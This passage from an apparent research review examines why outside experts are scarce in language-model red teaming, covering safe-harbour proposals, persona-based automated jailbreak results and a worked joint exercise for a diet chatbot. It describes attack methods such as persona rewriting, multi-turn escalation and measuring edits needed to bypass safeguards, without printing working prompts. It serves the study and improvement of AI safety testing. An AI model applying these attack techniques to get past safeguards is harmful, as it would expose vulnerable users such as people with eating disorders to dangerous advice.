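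Participants in Singapore and at Microsoft Research had more say over what counted as harm than most outside experts in company programmes, but less chance of getting anything fixed. Lutz and Weyl accept that this limit partly applies to their project. They suggest that communities could keep pressing companies by running their own audits after a model's release, which they can do without a company's invitation. Lutz and Weyl's audit cost less than $30 to run, though that figure cannot include the months of research behind it.

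Standing bodies might be another way to influence decisions, because their members can keep talking to officials after an exercise ends. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, studied two: NIST's US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of researchers and public officials. People often urge social researchers to "translate" their findings for policymakers. Oduro and colleagues argue that researchers need to build relationships with policymakers as well as write more clearly.

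Neither body is a red team, and a seat on one does not give a sociologist power over any test, but it could let them raise objections earlier. A researcher who already knew the officials at NIST might have persuaded them to consult dietitians before choosing the meal-planning scenario, whereas the 457 people who enrolled in the pilot could only attack the scenarios they were given.

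## Explanations for the gap and how well each is supported

Companies, medical researchers and public agencies have brought clinicians, linguists and clergy into red teaming, so nothing about the work itself rules them out. Yet none of the 22 dataset makers and users in the CHI interviews had worked with such people on red teaming. The interviews alone can't show why, because they included no one who had done so for comparison. The next best comparison is with companies that did involve outsiders, and with neighbouring fields such as computer security.

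### A task defined as attack and search

In war games and computer security, harm comes from an enemy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teams for language models have kept this idea, and so tend to look for a malicious user or an unexpected prompt. But a model may also cause harm without either, for instance by associating speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Machine-learning researchers then began to treat finding failures as a search through a huge space of prompts, and a researcher trying to speed up that search has little obvious reason to consult an anthropologist.

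Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as a search. The interviewees also tended to assess risks for a generic user rather than for specific groups such as children or elderly people. That could explain why experts are missing, because a team with no particular group in mind has no reason to consult an expert on any group. Singapore's two challenges fit this explanation, since the organisers needed judges who knew the local culture only when the subject was stereotypes.

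However, the two interviewees who saw red teaming as detecting bad content had not worked with outsiders either. Computer security has also made some room for other concerns despite its adversarial outlook. McGregor and Thompson (2025), in *Calibrating collaboration*, an interview study of security and privacy research, point to influential 1999 work on usability and to later conferences on usability and fairness. One designer they interviewed still had to bargain with security specialists over whether ease of use was part of security. She argued that people won't use a secure platform if it is a pain to use, which creates a bigger risk. The inherited framing probably does more to limit what outsiders can contribute than to keep them away.

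### Rewards for new attacks and comparable scores

Doctoral students need publications. If reviewers favour new attacks and scores they can compare with earlier ones, a student may see months spent with a sociologist on a better definition of harm as a poor use of time. A new definition also makes scores harder to compare, because the revised test no longer measures the same thing as the old one.

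Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed described such pressures. One chose a dataset because earlier papers in the same research community had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. Another was unenthusiastic about projects that only rewrite prompts, because they contribute little to the technology. The same person thought red teaming could naturally involve humanities and social science scholars, so valuing other disciplines evidently isn't enough to produce collaboration.

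Abeba Birhane and collaborators looked for such preferences in machine learning as a whole. They annotated 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). They read more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which values each paper promoted. Two people annotated 40 per cent of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, which is respectable agreement for a judgement of this kind. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87 per cent of the papers. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common, though authors rarely stated these values explicitly. *Metaethical Perspectives* adds that researchers who see performance rewarded pursue it in their own work, which reinforces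 the emphasis.

All these papers appeared before ChatGPT. Citations also show what researchers found useful, which may differ from what reviewers reject. Valuing performance doesn't exclude other disciplines in principle, since a clinician could improve performance by helping a team build a test that better predicts real harm. But measuring performance requires a standard that everyone accepts, and people from other disciplines are often most useful when they question that standard.

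Some venues reward joint work. CHI published the interviews with dataset makers, and McGregor and Thompson report that security publishers and funders increasingly encourage interdisciplinary research. A student with a mixed team might therefore still be able to publish, though at a different conference.

Companies are a useful comparison because they don't depend on academic papers the way university researchers do. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies have strong financial, reputational and regulatory reasons to make their products safe. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may lose customers or end up in court, so it has more reason than a doctoral student to pay a physician. The difference between the two groups could reflect their different rewards, but it could also reflect money, since companies have far more of it.

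### Too much to read and too little time

Machines can produce attacks and replies much faster than people can read them. The interviewee who had run a competition with more than two million chats said that even hiring people to look at them all was infeasible. At two minutes a chat, reading them would take about 67,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 37 people.

But a team doesn't need to read everything to check an automatic judge. To estimate the share of harmful chats to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, it could read a random sample of about

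n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

At the same speed, that is 36 hours of reading. Equally precise figures for each of 14 harm categories would take about 500 hours, and rare harms would take longer. Either would be a lot of reading for a student, but a funded laboratory could manage the smaller sample.

Several interviewees still did some human checking. One read samples of the output to get a feel for the model's behavior. Another had replies go through a machine, then a set of rules and finally "human eyes". One interviewee also warned that good LLM judges were expensive to use on a large scale. The volume of replies explains why teams automate most of the grading, but it doesn't explain why the people who check the rest are rarely specialists. It also doesn't affect the earlier work of deciding which harms to test, which takes a clinician the same time however many prompts the team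 then sends.

Speed is a better explanation for that part of the work. Most of the interviewees had been red teaming for two years or less, some for only a few months. Joint work is slow to start. In the literature McGregor and Thompson reviewed, teams often needed several conversations and several false starts before they shared a vocabulary. A student could publish an attack on the current model in that time, and the model might be obsolete by the end of a longer project.

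Companies face at least as many replies and have products to release, yet they find time for outside experts. Balazadeh and colleagues ran a mixed medical exercise in about two hours. Such short exercises suit a service role, though, because they leave little time to argue about what the test should measure.

### Permission to test

An outsider who wants to test a chatbot without the company's help usually needs an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that their terms of service commonly prohibited the methods red teamers use, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech. The terms are meant to stop abusers, but they also apply to researchers, and they let companies close researchers' accounts without an appeal or even sue them.

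Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions in such cases can cost hundreds of dollars. The laboratory in the CHI interviews that lost access to OpenAI's models had a similar experience.

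Fear of losing an account may also change what people test. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder attacks, or to study text instead of more shocking images. They also describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes, while people without contacts may never hear back. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers outside the elite circle also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, it leaves out people who were too afraid to start, who may be the most important group.

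Their remedy has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The rules would typically require researchers to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Without such a promise, a company in the United States might sue under laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The promise could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which matters for some tests of image generators.

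With a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise researchers' accounts. This is harder to run because a researcher's prompt can be identical to an abuser's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies that won't let others approve researchers could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Approval through universities or nonprofits would probably help other disciplines more, since a sociologist is more likely to know someone at a university than at OpenAI.

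Companies have adopted some of the safe harbour proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the limits of the protection remained unclear. About 350 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, in the months after the letter, companies still prohibited researchers from testing whether jailbroken chatbots could threaten national security.

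In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith tests of its own systems, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else sues them. The announcement names no company that has adopted it and does not mention account suspensions. The safe harbour covers AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

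*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy group Disclose.io, examines bills from seven US states. Four of the bills had become law by August. They mostly require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and none has a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model. Disclose.io infers that developers will have one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests from security testers. But this would mainly affect people who use a model to test other systems, and probably few of them are sociologists.

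Restricted access hinders red teaming, but computer scientists face it too, so it can only explain the gap if it hurts other disciplines more, which it may well do. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, the existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, so they could protect a security researcher who broke into an account but not a linguist who got the same company's chatbot to produce hate speech. Researchers can avoid having their accounts suspended by downloading a model such as Llama and running it themselves, but that takes equipment and skills that computer scientists are more likely to have.

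Confidentiality rules may also suit security researchers better than researchers in other fields. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's policy asks people to notify the company before disclosing a vulnerability, so that the two sides can coordinate the timing. Security researchers are used to waiting for a repair before they publish, but a sociologist who finds that a chatbot demeans speakers of a certain dialect may see no reason to keep this secret. Still, specialists have tested ordinary chatbots for bad advice about eating disorders, medicine and religion, so the restrictions don't stop everyone.

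### Pay, credit and control

Experts may also stay away because the compensation is poor. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies have compensated outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money. A computer scientist can use free access to run experiments for the next paper, while a historian may have little use for it. But the practice varies, and OpenAI promised in its call for Red Teaming Network members to pay them for their time.

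Company employees who do red teaming may have little linguistic, historical, legal or ethical training, and Gillespie and colleagues say that the companies' incentives neither require nor reward such expertise. Some teams include a specialist in social or cultural questions, but that person is also an employee and may hesitate to report that a product should not be released.

Control matters as well as pay. A human rights specialist interviewed by McGregor and Thompson had learned to distrust people who wanted only her contacts and showed no interest in what she needed. The designer in the same study phrased her questions to security colleagues so that they could always say no. That is a sensible way to keep a working relationship friendly, but it also shows that the final decision was theirs. The risk expert in *Organization Matters*, who worked from a prepared keyword list, had even less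 control.

Yet experts do accept such terms. Hundreds of physicians and other clinicians have worked for OpenAI while the company kept the main decisions for itself. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues do not report any expert turning down an invitation from their interviewees. Unequal terms are therefore a good explanation for why outside experts have so little influence once they join, but a weak explanation for why university teams have no outside experts.

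### What collaboration costs the outsider

McGregor and Thompson's study is the closest parallel to the CHI interviews, because it covers a neighbouring field from the perspective of people outside computing. They interviewed five who had recently co-written papers at leading conferences on security, privacy or human-computer interaction: a legal scholar who also litigates, a social scientist at a teaching college, a journalism professor, a human rights specialist and a designer at a security nonprofit. McGregor analysed the interviews for common themes, and the two researchers arrived at four after comparing these with earlier literature on interdisciplinary teams.

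The first explanation is that the fields use different vocabulary. To a computer scientist, "differential privacy" is a mathematical guarantee about how hard it is to identify a person in a dataset, while lawyers at one workshop took it to cover a range of privacy interests. The legal scholar found it "a slog" to help a security expert put his conclusions in terms a court would understand. The human rights specialist almost missed out on a job because she had the experience the hiring panel wanted but didn't use their terms for it, so most of them thought her unqualified on paper.

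Disciplines also disagree about what counts as knowledge. The journalism professor met computer science students who thought that writing a lead, the opening of a news story, was a form of bias. They expected the data to be clear without interpretation, whereas she assumed that somebody has to decide what matters. A red team could easily have the same argument over whether a clinician's reading of a chatbot's reply is evidence or opinion. The legal scholar raised the related problem that a court may need a different level of confidence than researchers in another field can provide.

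McGregor and Thompson call their third theme "currencies", the kinds of output a profession values. Computer security researchers publish their best work in conference proceedings, which the social scientist had to explain to colleagues who were used to journals. The journalism professor got little credit in either of her departments. Early in her career, computer scientists treated interdisciplinary work as a hobby. When she and her team later won a competitive grant from the US National Science Foundation, people in journalism did not understand what it meant, and she felt as if she "didn't do anything".

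The last theme is resources. The journalism professor considered $1,000 an amazing sum for a project, but a potential partner's department chair and dean in computer science thought it was too little, and the collaboration fell through. The social scientist was under no pressure to raise outside money, probably because she worked at a teaching college. She could choose partners without considering how much funding they would bring in, which few computer scientists at research universities can do.

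These disadvantages probably affect early-career researchers most. McGregor and Thompson cite earlier research suggesting that academics who specialise earn more, and note that junior researchers find it especially hard to persuade their departments to value joint work. Most of the people in the CHI interviews were doctoral students, who would have had little money to offer a partner and little power to change what either department rewarded.

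All five of McGregor and Thompson's interviewees had nevertheless kept up such collaborations for several years, and four of them for well over a decade. They liked working with graduate students and admired how well computer scientists organised teams. The legal scholar also found collaboration better than reading, because an outsider can't tell whether a two-year-old paper still represents the state of the art. This somewhat supports the view that a computer scientist who reads sociology without working with sociologists will miss things, although the legal scholar was talking about reading computer science.

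McGregor and Thompson interviewed people whose collaborations had succeeded, so they can show that the burdens of collaborating are real and that some people can bear them, but not how many others gave up or never began. They also don't measure how much income, funding or promotion a collaborator loses. None of the interviewees was discussing red teaming, so applying the findings to it is an inference, though a reasonable one because red teaming borrows so much from security.

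### Whether social scientists want the work

The gap could also exist because social scientists haven't tried to join red teaming or don't want to. Gillespie and colleagues note that some critics consider it a kind of "security theater" that hides the reckless release of harmful products. A sociologist who agreed would have good reason not to lend it credibility by taking part. Shoemaker similarly worries that literary scholars would become complicit. Social scientists may also lack interest, which could explain the lag in their citations of AI research that Frank and colleagues found in 2019.

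Other evidence, however, suggests that people from other fields are willing to take part. Gillespie and colleagues, who trained in fields including psychology, design and the study of labour, want to do joint research with computer scientists. All four worked at Microsoft Research, so they are hardly typical, but the anthropologists, lawyers and physicians who have tested models for companies also chose to take part.

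The two sides may want different things. The computer scientists who welcomed outside help wanted someone to check an answer about poison gas or supply better categories of harm. Gillespie and colleagues want to study the values behind red teaming and the conditions of the people who do it, and they object to research that only tries to improve the tests "for the model's sake". Even if both sincerely favoured collaboration, a sociologist who shares their interests might turn down an offer to label replies, and a computer scientist with a deadline might turn down a study of working conditions.

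The number of applicants to OpenAI's network from each field would help show how much interest each field has. Few applications from sociologists would support the rival explanation, particularly if sociologists had known about the call, whereas many would suggest that companies and research teams were overlooking willing candidates.

### Which explanations have the best support

The table ranks the six causes by how well the evidence supports them as reasons for the gap, with the strongest at the top.

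| Cause | What the evidence shows | What is plausible but not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Some practitioners chose data for comparability or preferred technical novelty; influential machine-learning papers stress performance | Researchers avoid mixed teams because they expect fewer or less valued publications |
| Inherited framing | Nearly all the CHI interviewees saw red teaming as a search | They would have sought outside experts if they had seen it differently |
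| Scale and speed | Teams automate grading because they can't read every reply | Short deadlines stop them from consulting specialists about which harms to test |
| Access | Companies have suspended researchers' accounts, and early legal protections favoured security research | The restrictions deter other disciplines more than computer scientists |
| Costs to outsiders | Five successful collaborators in security and privacy faced them | The same costs prevent collaborations in red teaming from starting |
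| Unequal terms | Companies usually set the question, and some have paid in prestige or free use of models | Many experts refuse to take part for these reasons |

Rewards rank first because they explain both why outsiders are absent from university projects and why they are present in companies. The next three causes explain this less well, because companies also inherited the adversarial framing and have more replies to read and more secrets to protect than universities do. Rewards rank only slightly above framing, because nobody has shown that a conference rejected a red-teaming paper for involving another discipline. The last two causes rank low mainly because researchers have hardly studied them in red teaming, and a survey of experts who declined to take part could raise either one's rank. The same survey would test the rival explanation, which for now rests on a few published objections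 and some old citation counts.

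## What joint red teaming would need

Researchers have proposed many ways to give other disciplines a larger part in red teaming, and most have been tried separately. Apparently nobody has yet combined them in one exercise where people from outside computer science share in the decisions throughout, from first listing the harms to making the final repairs.

### Proposals and trials

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues end their interview study with three recommendations. A red team should set its scenarios in a real context, with particular users and a particular product, instead of looking for as many failures as possible. It should define harms with domain experts, because general taxonomies often have no category for risks such as those that affect children. It should also judge whole conversations, because replies that are harmless individually can be dangerous together.

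Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming before a system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They also want a standard form for reporting flaws, and centres that pass each report to everyone it concerns. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama models. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards, testing the whole product as well as the model inside it, and letting a small group of users try the product before general release.

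| Proposal | Who made it | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Set scenarios in a real context | Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Faith leaders did this with ChatGPT |
| Define harms with domain experts | Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Winecoff and Klyman did this with eating-disorder specialists |
| Judge whole conversations | Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Google's STAR study did this with dialogues of about 16 turns |
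| Red-team a system from first idea to retirement | Majumdar and colleagues | Apparently none in public |
| Send standard flaw reports to everyone affected | Majumdar and colleagues | Established in computer security, proposed for AI |
| Test with and without safeguards | CSET | OpenAI has given outside experts both kinds of model |
| Hold joint conference tracks with mixed reviewers | Roytburg and Miller | None reported |
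| Build a network of scholars who study red teaming | Gillespie and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues planned a 2024 workshop to start one |

The last two proposals, both from Roytburg and Miller, concern research as a whole. They want conferences to hold tracks in which technical and social scientists must write papers together and reviewers from both groups assess them. This would directly address academic rewards, the best-supported explanation for the gap. Authors could satisfy such a rule by adding a sociologist's name to a finished paper, so reviewers would need to ask what each author had changed. Roytburg and Miller also want shared benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. For diet advice, the model would have to withhold dangerous plans from boys as reliably as from girls.

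The network that Gillespie and colleagues call for could collect what organisers of joint exercises learn about recruiting, paying and looking after team members. At present, each new organiser has to work most of this out alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give diet advice to anyone aged 13 or over. The team, timetable and figures below are illustrative. The procedure combines the published proposals, with additions where those proposals leave gaps.

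Twelve people take part: four engineers, a psychiatrist, a psychologist, a dietitian, a sociolinguist who studies online eating-disorder communities, three adults who have recovered from an eating disorder, and a welfare officer who does no testing. A panel of two engineers, two clinicians and one of the recovered adults votes on disputed questions, so neither the engineers nor the clinicians can win a vote on their own.

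| Weeks | Step | Who takes part | Who has the final say | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide what the chatbot is for | Whole team and the product manager | The company | What the chatbot may do and must never do |
| 2–3 | Agree on harms and grading rules | Whole team | The panel | The list, the rules and any outvoted objections |
| 4–5 | Hold 360 test conversations | Engineers, clinicians and sociolinguist | Each tester, within the agreed list | Transcripts, settings and what the tester was trying to do |
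| 6–7 | Judge the conversations | A clinician and a non-clinician for each one | The panel, if a third reader can't settle a dispute | Every rating and the reasons for it |
| 8–9 | Repair the chatbot | Engineers, with clinicians checking the changes | The panel for serious harms, the company for the rest | An answer to every finding |
| 10 | Hold and judge 80 new conversations | The same testers and judges | The panel | Remaining failures and any new ones |

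Each of the eight testers holds 45 conversations of about ten turns in the first round. At 20 minutes per conversation, each tester spends an hour and a half a day for two weeks. Two people then judge each conversation, taking ten minutes each. If a quarter of the first 360 conversations need a third reader, testing and judging will take about 310 hours, including the retest. Meetings add 20 hours per member, bringing the total to about 550 hours. At an average of $100 an hour, that costs $55,000, not counting the engineers' work on repairs.

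An AI company can easily afford that, but it may not want to wait ten weeks. It can save time by starting while the product is still being designed, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend, so that the first three weeks cause no delay. It can also reuse the harm list and grading rules for the next model.

A doctoral student could not afford the full exercise, but $2,000 would buy 20 hours of a clinician's time at the same rate. The clinician could spend ten hours on the harms and rules and ten grading 60 conversations. This would be joint design only if the clinician could change the student's research question.

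### Agreeing on the harms

In the first week, the team asks whether the chatbot should give diet advice to 13-year-olds at all. The company has the final say because the chatbot is its product, but it must give its reasons in writing. Majumdar and colleagues also advise settling what a system must never do, which often exposes unstated assumptions. CSET suggests the reverse, listing the few things a model may do and testing cases near the limits of that list. For users under 18, the team might permit recipes, general facts about food and help with finding a doctor, and forbid weight-loss targets.

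The team can start from Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories and ask the recovered members and the sociolinguist what they leave out.

Grading rules also need to count excessive caution as a failure. NIST (2025) did this in a pilot evaluation that included a meal planner. The planner failed if it gave a user prohibited content, such as a recipe with an ingredient the user was allergic to, or if it withheld content it was supposed to provide. However, NIST defined prohibited content mainly by the user's restrictions and preferences, because it intended the meal planner to represent personalisation problems in general. Under that definition, a planner could pass by giving someone with anorexia the tiny portions they asked for.

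Some disagreements will remain after three weeks of discussion. The psychiatrist might want the chatbot to never help a minor lose weight, while the dietitian might allow it on a doctor's advice. The panel votes and records the losing argument. The judges can grade the relevant conversations under both rules, so readers can see how much the choice of rule affects the results.

This step depends heavily on the recovered members, and the company could end up using them for cheap labour. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research finding that such consultations tend to take people's contributions without giving them power over decisions. In this exercise, the recovered members have a vote on the panel and earn the same hourly pay as the engineers. Zhang and colleagues promised workshop participants an acknowledgment if not co-authorship in any resulting publication. That is a good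 minimum, but people who have had an eating disorder should also be able to stay anonymous.

### Holding the conversations

A red teamer may have to pretend to be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Gillespie and colleagues describe, for example, a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. The engineers and clinicians in this exercise can plan such conversations in pairs. The clinician describes the person's situation, and the engineer suggests ways to make the chatbot lose track of it.

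Testers follow the harm list in half the conversations and choose the subject of the rest. After each session, they say whether the application produced anything harmful outside the scenario, a question NIST asked its own red teamers. It takes little time to answer and can help the team find a category of harm it forgot.

The testers use the complete product, including any memory and web search. A search tool might bring in advice from a forum that encourages eating disorders, even if the model would never have written it on its own. The engineers also try some of the opening questions on a version without safeguards. If both versions give the same dangerous advice, the safeguards aren't helping.

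### Simulated patients and experts

A language model can play a teenager or a dietitian for much less than $100 an hour. The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* tested how much such personas improve automated attacks. It took up to 150 harmful requests from HarmBench and built on RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites requests by risk category and style of attack. GPT-4o then rewrote the requests from a persona's viewpoint and judged whether the attacks worked. The table gives averages across six target models. The variety score is higher when prompts share fewer words.

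| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Expert red teamers, generated to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, generated to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The first version of *PersonaTeaming*, from September 2025, also got its best overall results by combining generated expert personas with RainbowPlus.

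Personas with hostile aims clearly raised the success rate, but personas of ordinary users barely changed it. That is discouraging for the diet chatbot, where ordinary users are the main concern. The best persona, the historical revisionist, worked largely by moving harmful requests into earlier eras, which is a good jailbreak but requires little of a historian's knowledge. The variety score also measures differences in wording rather than in harm, so a hundred differently worded requests for the same crash diet could score well.

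Neither version appears to have compared a simulated expert with a real one. In the 2026 version, 11 industry practitioners tried a tool that let them write personas and edit the resulting prompts. They broadly agreed that it should not replace human red teamers. One noticed that most prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Participants who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With only 11 people, these correlations are weak evidence that human revision matters.

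GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might play a far more convincing teenager. To check, the team could mix simulated conversations with ones its own members wrote, then ask outside eating-disorder specialists to grade them all without knowing which were which. If the simulated ones revealed just as many kinds of harm, the company could reasonably use fewer human testers next time.

For now, personas are probably best used to produce variations after people have written the first conversations. If the personas came first, testers might polish them and never think of anything else. *PersonaTeaming* advises describing a persona's circumstances rather than supposed traits of a group, involving people with relevant experience when the stakes are high, and checking who is missing.

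### Protecting the testers

Pretending to be someone who wants to starve can be distressing, even when the other party is a program. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was virtual. Participants showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though weaker ones than when they could see and hear her.

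Pendse and colleagues look for remedies in professions with similar strains. Actors "de-role" after a performance, using small rituals to separate themselves from the character, and then debrief with colleagues. Red teamers who work remotely could similarly use a separate account and chat program for testing. Conflict photographers treat distressing images like radiation, whose harm depends on the dose, and learn their own warning signs, such as missed deadlines, tearfulness or nausea. Researchers who study social workers recommend giving each person a varied caseload.

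In the diet exercise, nobody spends more than about two hours a day on testing or judging. Testers alternate harmful conversations with ordinary questions that check for excessive refusal, and each day ends with a short group debriefing. Testers may write about the user in the third person if that helps. Participants in the *PersonaTeaming* study were more willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote as an invented character than as themselves. But the added distance may make the conversations less realistic, so the team should not require the third person.

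Eating disorders pose an additional risk because any member of the team, including the engineers, may have had one. Anyone can therefore skip a task without giving a reason and still receive full pay for the session. Without full pay, people who need the money might carry on when they ought to stop. The three members who have recovered from an eating disorder don't have to read transcripts. If all three decline, each of the other five non-clinicians judges 72 of the first 360 conversations instead of 45.

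The welfare officer should know the work well and should not pass on private conversations to the company. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring workers' well-being can turn into surveillance, and that confidentiality agreements have kept people from speaking about their working conditions. Pendse and colleagues note that such agreements may not cover emotional experiences. The contract should state explicitly that testers can discuss their emotional experiences with a therapist, family or other red teamers.

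Organisers also need a better measure of success than whether anyone asked for help. Gillespie and colleagues argue that organisers can't infer an event was safe because nobody used its on-call therapists, since people may stay away out of stigma or fear for their jobs. An anonymous questionnaire before the exercise, after it and a month later would be more informative. It would also begin to test whether the remedies help red teamers, which Pendse and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with other jobs.

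### Judging whole conversations

A chatbot might suggest a light meal in each of three replies that together amount to dangerously little food for a day. A judge who saw each reply separately could pass all three. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which certain models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. They want evaluators to follow a conversation from turn to turn and catch when harmless questions turn harmful. The judges in this exercise therefore rate the whole conversation on a four-point scale and mark the first turn where the chatbot should have answered differently. Engineers can use these marks to build a monitor that intervenes during a conversation.

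A clinician and a non-clinician rate each conversation independently, and neither rates one they wrote. Large disagreements go to a third reader, as in STAR. All the ratings stay in the record, because an average would hide the disagreement from the engineers who have to choose a fix.

The form also needs an option for judges who can't tell. In NIST's pilot, annotators judging whether an application had broken its rules chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 answers, or 15 per cent. If a clinician often can't tell whether a meal plan is dangerous without knowing the user's age or weight, the chatbot probably shouldn't have offered the plan without asking for those details.

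### Answering and publishing the findings

The company replies to each finding by repairing the fault, restricting the feature, accepting the risk or disputing the finding. Each reply includes a reason and the name of the person responsible, and each promised repair has a date and a test. Majumdar and colleagues do not expect organisations to remove every risk a red team finds, but they warn that red teaming without such follow-up is merely a performance. OpenAI's record of which outside advice on gpt-oss it accepted and which it rejected is a precedent for such written replies.

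The panel's power over serious harms has no such precedent among company programmes that have published their terms. If the panel finds that the chatbot still encourages minors to starve themselves, the company can't release diet advice for minors until the panel accepts a fix. Many companies would refuse this. CSET considers liability and regulation as ways to make companies test more carefully, and suggests that rules about harm to specific groups, such as children, may be easier to pass than broad ones. It also notes that harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open.

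Publishing everything could help people who want to misuse the chatbot. A public report can include the harm categories, the grading rules, the number of failures and the company's answers, but leave out working prompts, extreme diets and ways to hide an illness. The company and approved researchers would get the full transcripts. Developers of similar chatbots should also get enough detail to test for the same faults, and the reporting centres proposed by Majumdar and colleagues could arrange this. For chemical or biological weapons, even team members should see only the material they need, because combining several specialists' answers could create a dangerous document.

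The agreement still applies after release. The clinicians must be told before any change of model, and each change requires another round of 80 conversations. The specialists who vetted the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa had no such protection.

### Telling whether joint work did better

A company could learn something by comparing one joint team with one technical team, although a convincing experiment would need dozens of teams. The company would give the technical team the same 550 hours as the joint team and have both sets of findings judged by people who don't know which team produced them.

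Suppose the technical team finds 12 distinct serious harms and the joint team finds 15, with nine in common. The joint team has found six harms that the other missed, but it has missed three itself. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough idea of how many harms exist:

N ≈ (12 × 15) / 9 = 20

The two teams have found 18 harms between them, so about two would remain. This assumes that a team is as likely to find one harm as another. Both teams will tend to find the obvious harms, which makes the estimate too low, but differences in what they look for can make it too high. CSET wants a way to say that one system has had better red teaming than another, and even a rough estimate would help with that.

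Repairing the chatbot matters more than counting its failures. The exercise ends with new conversations to test the repairs. Replaying old ones wouldn't test them properly, because the user's later messages would respond to things the chatbot no longer says. If 30 per cent of the first 360 conversations failed and 10 per cent of the 80 new ones did, the improvement would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about eight points. The judges would also check that the chatbot had not improved its score by refusing ordinary questions about food.

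CSET proposes another measure, edit distance, which counts how many characters or words a tester must change to get past the safeguards. If the number rises after a repair, the chatbot has become harder to trick. But the measure suits jailbreaks better than diet advice, where changing "my friend" to "I" is a tiny edit that may completely change what a good answer is.

Success in tests should eventually lead to less harm in ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations. It combined scripted prompts, red teaming and field tests, in which people used the applications for everyday tasks. In the published example of a meal planner, the risk score out of 10, where higher is worse, was 6.30 for scripted prompts, 3.39 for red teaming and 2.80 for field tests. The scripted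 prompts were eight ordinary requests about holiday hamburgers and hot dogs, yet they produced a worse score than people trying to break the application. Eight prompts are too few to prove much, but the result is a good reason not to rely on attacks alone.

The meal planner got a risk score of 2.03 based on field testers' own impressions and 3.56 from annotators who read the conversations. The two groups answered different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, user satisfaction would be a particularly bad measure for the diet chatbot, because a teenager with anorexia might be happy with a dangerous plan.

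A small trial release would probably miss the worst failures. If 2 per cent of users had an eating disorder and one in fifty of their conversations went seriously wrong, about four in every 10,000 conversations would be serious failures. A trial with 1,000 conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none. It could still show how real users phrase their questions and how often the chatbot refuses reasonable ones.

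Before starting, the company should write down what result would persuade it that joint work was not worth the trouble. For example, a technical team that had read the clinical guidelines might find as many serious harms as the joint team and produce repairs that held up equally well. The company could then use clinicians only to check the grades.
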